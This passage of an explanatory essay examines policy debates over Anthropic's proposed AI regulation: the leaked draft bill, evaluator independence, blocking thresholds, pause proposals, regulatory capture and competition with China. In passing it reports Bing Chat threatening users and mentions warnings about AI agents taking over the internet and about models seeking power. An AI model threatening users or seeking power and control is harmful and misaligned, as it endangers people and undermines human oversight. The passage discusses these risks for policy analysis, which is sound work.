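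Hashim considers Anthropic's draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which has standards and licensing requirements for evaluators. The draft has none and would not let the Commerce Department add them later. It would also make a dangerous model harder to block, and would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending one because of catastrophic risk. However, Hashim considers the draft's provisions on company security, failures to contain a model and automated AI research better than the Act's.

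Safety advocates criticized each of the main provisions. The draft let developers pay their own evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available". This seems right, because a developer that dislikes a strict evaluator can hire another next time, and without licensing nobody removes the lax ones. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft required the court to consider the harm a blocking order might do to the developer, its users and the public, but not the harm of leaving the model available. Nat Purser of AVERI argued that a law that overrides state safety laws should at least create a federal system that can change over time. Amodei's own case strengthens that objection, since he has long warned that fixed requirements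 become outdated.

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied in a statement, which Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces with objections in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said the company had shared the text with a few congressional offices that wanted to see how its framework might look as a bill, and that the text did not include everything Anthropic wanted. He promised to revise the preemption language so that states clearly kept a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a company's ability to shut down a model.

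Cimino argued that the power to block a model is substantial and that courts should guard against its abuse, as they do when regulators respond to urgent workplace or chemical dangers. He accepted that the bar could not be so high that the government never used the power. Mowshowitz answered that mistakes with frontier AI may be irreversible, so the government should be able to block a model first and defend the decision in court afterwards. Anthropic's fear of abuse is reasonable, but quick court review would protect companies even if the law set a lower threshold of harm. The draft combined court approval with a high threshold, but its critics could accept court approval without accepting the high threshold.

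Cimino also said the risk threshold came directly from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider it. The figures do come from that law, SB 53, but it uses them mainly to define which risks companies must assess and disclose, and it requires those risks to be foreseeable and material, not imminent. The draft's imminence test is closer to the one Anthropic requested for SB 1047 in 2024, so Anthropic carried over a condition from the period when it thought the evidence was too thin for binding rules.

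Amodei's November principles restored much of what the draft lacked. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as adding that complying with an AI law should not protect a company from liability for harm.

On December 7 Amodei acknowledged mistakes in the drafting. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reports that he had not read the text. He said his team had gone beyond its task by producing a complete document, and that the preemption language was too broad. He maintained that Anthropic's position had not changed, and said he would personally join its lobbying in the coming months. His account explains how the draft could differ from his essays, but not why a spokesperson had told Congress to act on a text that Amodei had not read.

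### A $400 million risk under three sets of rules

Suppose an evaluator finds that a large developer's new model could cause $400 million in damage through cyberattacks, with no deaths or injuries. The evaluator cannot say when an attack might happen.

SB 53 would not have required the developer to hire the evaluator. The damage is below the law's $1 billion threshold for catastrophic risk, so the developer could leave the finding out of its public risk summary. It would have to act on the finding only if its own framework promised safeguards against smaller cyberattacks. The state could fine the developer for breaking that promise but could not block the model under SB 53.

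Amodei's June proposal would make the test mandatory, with cyberattacks as one of the four areas covered. If the government judged the risk unacceptable, it could block the model or let the developer release it after adding safeguards. It could act despite the uncertain date, and no minimum amount of damage would be required.

The leaked draft would also require an evaluation, but the Commerce Department could not obtain an order to block the model because the damage is too small and the danger is not demonstrably imminent. For the same reasons, the evaluator would not have to alert the department within 72 hours. Victims could still sue after an attack, and Cimino said the government would keep its other national security powers.

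If the estimate rose to $2 billion and the model could carry out the attacks without meaningful human oversight, the finding would count as a catastrophic risk under SB 53. The leaked draft would still allow a blocking order only if the department could show that the danger was imminent. That would often be difficult, because the timing of a cyberattack depends on when somebody decides to use the model for one.

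A defender of the draft could reply that withdrawing a widely used model might cost the public more than $400 million. That is a good reason to make the government weigh the costs before it blocks a model, but under the leaked draft nobody could weigh them in this case.

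## Objections from pause advocates and from opponents of regulation

People who want a pause in AI development think Amodei demands too much evidence before he supports strong rules, while many opponents of regulation think he demands too little. Critics on both sides also distrust him because he runs an AI company.

### Whether evidence comes in time

Rules that wait for evidence are useless if the danger arrives first, and Anthropic's dates allow a rough test of whether that is happening. On October 31, 2024, Anthropic urged governments to act within eighteen months and warned that the window for prevention was "closing fast". When that period ended in late April 2026, California had a transparency law in force and New York's governor had signed another, but Congress had passed no equivalent and neither state required outside testing of models. In June, Amodei worried that policymakers'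 early actions were "at least a year out of step" with AI.

Anthropic's forecast was good, which strengthens the objection. In 2023 the company warned that frontier models might pose real cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks within two to three years, and the cyber abilities of Mythos Preview appeared on that schedule. If legislators had trusted the forecast, they could have had rules ready.

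Legislation also takes time. SB 53 took effect about a year after it was introduced. A federal testing law introduced in June 2026 that moved as quickly would take effect in mid-2027. Amodei's September warning about a swarm of agents taking over the internet covers March to September 2027, so the law would take effect partway through that period.

Amodei answers that early rules tend to miss the real risks. This argument draws on the Collingridge dilemma, the observation that people often can't anticipate a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. His answer is plausible for detailed technical standards, but less convincing for a simple duty to let outsiders test a model, which he had himself requested in 2023.

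Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with their AI systems, from process rules, which limit how they do it. They accept that thin evidence can justify postponing substantive rules, but they consider it a reason to pass process rules immediately, because those rules produce evidence. Their 15 proposals include incident reports and whistleblower protections, as Amodei's first step does. They also recommended independent risk assessments, sixteen months before Amodei called for binding tests. Legislators could therefore have taken a stronger first step without knowing which danger would appear first.

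They also doubt that evidence will accumulate unless the law requires it. Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing Chat assistant threatened users in 2023. Lawyers advise companies not to put hazards in writing, because opposing lawyers could use the documents in court. The tobacco and fossil fuel industries delayed regulation by insisting on more proof.

In a 2024 article defending evidence-based policy, Rishi Bommasani and sixteen other researchers argued that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before policymakers make "highly committal" policy. They also asked for a blueprint that would recommend policies for different conditions, which would help supply the triggers that Amodei does not state. Casper and colleagues call the article's goals unworkably vague and note that five of its authors had industry ties it did not disclose. But the two groups may disagree less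 than this suggests, because requiring a company to let in an outside assessor commits a government to very little.

### The burden of proof

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, wants governments to halt its development. In *The Problem*, MIRI calls human extinction "the default outcome" if they do not. Harlan Stewart, who works in MIRI communications, discussed his objections to Amodei's January essay with Shapira in *What Dario Amodei Misses In "The Adolescence of Technology"*. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz quotes Stewart's more direct reply to Amodei, "You flipped the burden of proof."

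Stewart cites a 2023 statement in which Anthropic said it should act as though it might be in a pessimistic scenario unless it had sufficient evidence that it was not. In January 2026, Amodei wanted stronger evidence of danger before anyone took much more significant action. The comparison is not quite fair, because the 2023 statement concerned Anthropic's own conduct, while Amodei was discussing what governments should impose on everyone. But Anthropic weakened that defense a month later, when it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally.

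Amodei replies that the case for inevitable doom rests on "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives". He says people who don't build AI systems underestimate how often neat theories about them turn out to be wrong. He accepts a more moderate worry, that models develop strange behaviors and some of these could be persistent and destructive. In November he wrote that the right choices could make the risks very small. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei mostly asserts this optimism rather than arguing for it.

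Nobody can currently prove that a much more powerful model will be safe, or that it will be catastrophic. Requiring developers to prove safety would therefore lead to a long pause, while requiring critics to prove danger would let development continue. Amodei moved partway toward the critics in June by proposing mandatory tests before release. He compared AI models to airplanes and drugs, whose makers have to show that their products are safe. But under his proposal the government would block a model only after finding an unacceptable risk, which leaves much of the burden of proof on the regulator.

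Critics also dislike how Amodei describes them. In January he warned against "doomerism", meaning both a belief that doom is inevitable and a quasi-religious way of thinking about AI risk. Mowshowitz, who does not speak for pause groups and thinks the 2023 open letter calling for a pause was a mistake, regards the word as an ad hominem attack. He also disputes Amodei's claim that pessimists assume a model will single-mindedly pursue one narrow goal. He argues that their case does not need this assumption, because power is useful for almost any mix of goals.

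Amodei said that many people had thought soberly about AI risks for years, and he aimed his criticism at the sensational voices of 2023 and 2024. He named none of them, so readers cannot tell whether he meant MIRI's researchers or excitable social media users. Mowshowitz is right that the argument that AI will seek power doesn't depend on it having a single goal. Amodei's better point is that models pick up a wide range of humanlike motives from their training data, which makes it harder to predict from theory that they will seek power. By September, Amodei was noting that Anthropic's own warnings had led to accusations of "doomerism".

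### Slowing, pausing and China

In January Amodei called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if one company held back, others would build the technology nearly as fast, and if every democracy held back, authoritarian countries would keep going. He thought only "a slight moderation" of the pace was possible. Export controls on chips would delay autocracies for a few years, and democracies could spend some of that time building AI more carefully.

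Amodei and his industry then moved toward supporting a slowdown. In June, CNA's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026) reported Anthropic's view that a real pause would require major companies in several countries, most notably the US and China, to stop at the same time under rules that everyone could verify. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. Amodei called for slower progress in September, arguing that researchers could now make good use of extra time.

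Amodei still opposed a pause on November 30, when he called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". Six days later he said the US should pause only as part of a global move that included China, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). He called the chances of China joining "very low" but said "we should try". Amodei also wanted the pause to be verifiable, according to Betz's *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (2026).

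Amodei's opinion of China's willingness to stop has barely changed since January, but he has changed his mind about the value of time. Calling a pause "undesirable" is harder to reconcile with saying "we should try". One of his November reasons for rejecting a pause, that authoritarian states must not build AI first, doesn't apply if China stops too. But his other reasons, the benefits of AI and his belief that people can build it safely, apply to any pause.

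Lifland disagrees with Amodei about the order of events, and wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks the pause would gain time and show China that the US is serious. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the US would resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead would allow.

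Amodei rejects a unilateral pause and considers a partial slowdown more realistic. AsiaOne reports that he expects democracies to constrain China with security and export measures, and China to limit its own development because AI threatens the Communist Party. His plan preserves more of the American lead than Lifland's, which risks part of it in the hope that China would respond to a show of restraint. But Amodei's plan is adequate only if a year or two of extra safety research would be enough.

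On November 18, the day before Anthropic's initial public offering, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety released a statement calling the company "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also cited Anthropic's abandoned pause commitment. They counted more than 1,000 signatures by November 24, including those of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. The signers ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster. Signers could agree that Anthropic's behavior contradicts its warnings while wanting opposite laws, so the statement is weak evidence of support for a pause.

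In his November essay, Amodei defended the strategy behind that behavior, arguing that a leading company can attract recruits and customers by adopting a safety practice, which competitors then copy. He admitted that being ahead also accelerates the field, and said Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. Nobody has measured whether Anthropic has improved its competitors' practices enough to make up for the extra speed.

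### Regulatory capture

Opponents of regulation explain Anthropic's behavior as an attempt at regulatory capture, in which companies shape regulation to serve themselves. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, accused the company in October 2025 of using fear to pursue capture. He said the resulting state laws were hurting start-ups. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, also made the charge of capture in June 2026, and Sacks repeated it in response to Amodei's November principles.

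Amodei replied to Sacks in October 2025 that Anthropic would gain nothing by harming start-ups, which are among its most important customers. He also pointed to SB 53's revenue threshold. This is a good answer about start-ups, most of which will never train a frontier model, but it barely addresses large competitors. If the law required every frontier company to run classifiers and admit embedded evaluators, Anthropic would have less to change than a company that does neither.

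Two of Anthropic's competitors, OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk, endorsed Amodei's September essay, as AsiaOne notes. However, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception outside Anthropic" for his proposals. Altman's and Musk's support makes it less likely that the rules would favor Anthropic alone, but the leading companies could still all benefit from limits that make it harder for others to catch up.

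Even a company with selfish motives can propose a good rule. Casper and colleagues, who are deeply suspicious of the industry's influence on research, also include outside risk assessments on their list. Their support doesn't prove that assessments work, but it shows that the idea appeals to people with no stake in Anthropic. Suspicion about motive is a better reason to check a proposal's details than to reject it. The evaluator and preemption provisions in Anthropic's leaked draft bill, for example, would serve AI companies whatever Amodei intended.

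### Speculative risks and existing law

Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued in a December 2024 essay quoted by Casper and colleagues that governments should keep the existing legal regime until they understood AI's marginal risks, meaning the dangers it adds to those of other computer systems. He thought the discussion still rested largely on "research questions and hypotheticals". Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress from California had objected to SB 1047 on similar grounds, citing a lack of scientific evidence that advanced models cause mass casualties.

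Anthropic had partly agreed two months before Casado wrote. It said frontier models gave people relatively little help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons beyond what existing software and the internet offered, but that this extra help was growing rapidly. It also reported that the best models' score on a test of real coding problems had risen from about 2 percent to 49 percent in a year. The cyber abilities of Mythos Preview have since made Casado's objection much weaker for cyberattacks. His demand for evidence of marginal risk remains reasonable for biological weapons, where Anthropic's own long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results.

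Some people who want to be tougher on AI companies also favor relying on existing law. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, has said the agency could enforce its rules against these companies more aggressively. Existing law suits many harms, such as fraud or a defective product, where a court can order compensation for the victim. It is less suitable for an attack that disables a power grid, because no developer could pay for all the damage.

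Other skeptics would regulate particular uses of AI rather than general models. Anthropic replied in 2024 that the same model can write code, summarize documents or help with an attack, so rules should cover the model's basic properties, such as its safeguards. It added that frontier models are the easiest part of the industry to track because training them takes so much money and hardware. Anthropic's reply is persuasive for catastrophic misuse, since a law about medical or hiring software would not help if someone used a general chatbot to plan an attack.

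### Newcomers, open models and the race with China

Even people who accept the risks may think testing and licensing cost too much. In his Lawfare essay, Frazier uses Amodei's principle of surgical intervention against many state AI laws and bills, which he thinks impose more burden than necessary. A related objection applies to Amodei's June proposal, which sets a computing-power threshold and mentions no exemption for companies with little revenue. A newcomer with one frontier model would therefore need the same tests as Google.

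A newcomer could probably afford the required evaluations, since Anthropic estimated that the hardware for a frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Delay is a bigger problem, because a large company can sell its older models while it waits for approval, but a newcomer may have nothing else to sell. If only a few evaluators had licenses, the wait could be long.

Anthropic also addressed the worry that regulation would harm open models, whose weights anyone can download and modify. It wanted rules based on measured risk that neither favor nor disfavor open models. A neutral test could still be much harder for open models to pass. Users can retrain an open model to remove its safeguards, and a developer cannot force them to run a classifier. The government also could not reverse a release, because people would already have copies. If a model could help someone make a biological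 weapon, these are good reasons to keep its weights private. For less dangerous models, the same test should let developers publish the weights.

Lofgren and the other members of Congress also feared that SB 1047 could damage American competitiveness. Anthropic answered that quick tests would spare harmless models, and that stronger security would make it harder for foreign governments to steal American models. It also expected some safety research to speed up AI progress. These replies support transparency and testing better than they support a slowdown.

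Amodei agrees that falling behind China would be disastrous. He has compared a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing World War II Marines. Opponents of regulation use the same argument against him that he uses against a unilateral pause. His answer, to use part of the American lead for safety, depends on the size of that lead. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day waiting period would shorten it by about four months if China didn't slow down. This may be acceptable if the lead is two years, but not if it is six months.

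### Who should set the terms

Dave Karpf, who studies politics and technology, thinks Amodei sincerely believes in the danger but puts his commercial ambitions first. In September Karpf observed that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. He argued that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company would revise them if they got in its way. He therefore thinks it is a mistake to let the industry shape its own regulation, even if its leaders mean well.

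Karpf's main example is the embedded evaluators. He points out that bank supervisors, Amodei's model for them, work inside banks only because the government requires it. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. If Anthropic's investors funded salaries that matched its engineers', the evaluators would depend on the people they were checking. If they earned a fifth as much, many would eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic.

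Karpf overstates when he says Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself, since the September essay called on governments to require embedded evaluators at other companies. The November principles added government power to block training. But a legal requirement would not solve the pay problem, because public agencies would also struggle to match AI companies' salaries. Congress could charge the companies a fee, as New York does, and bar evaluators from working for a company they had recently inspected.
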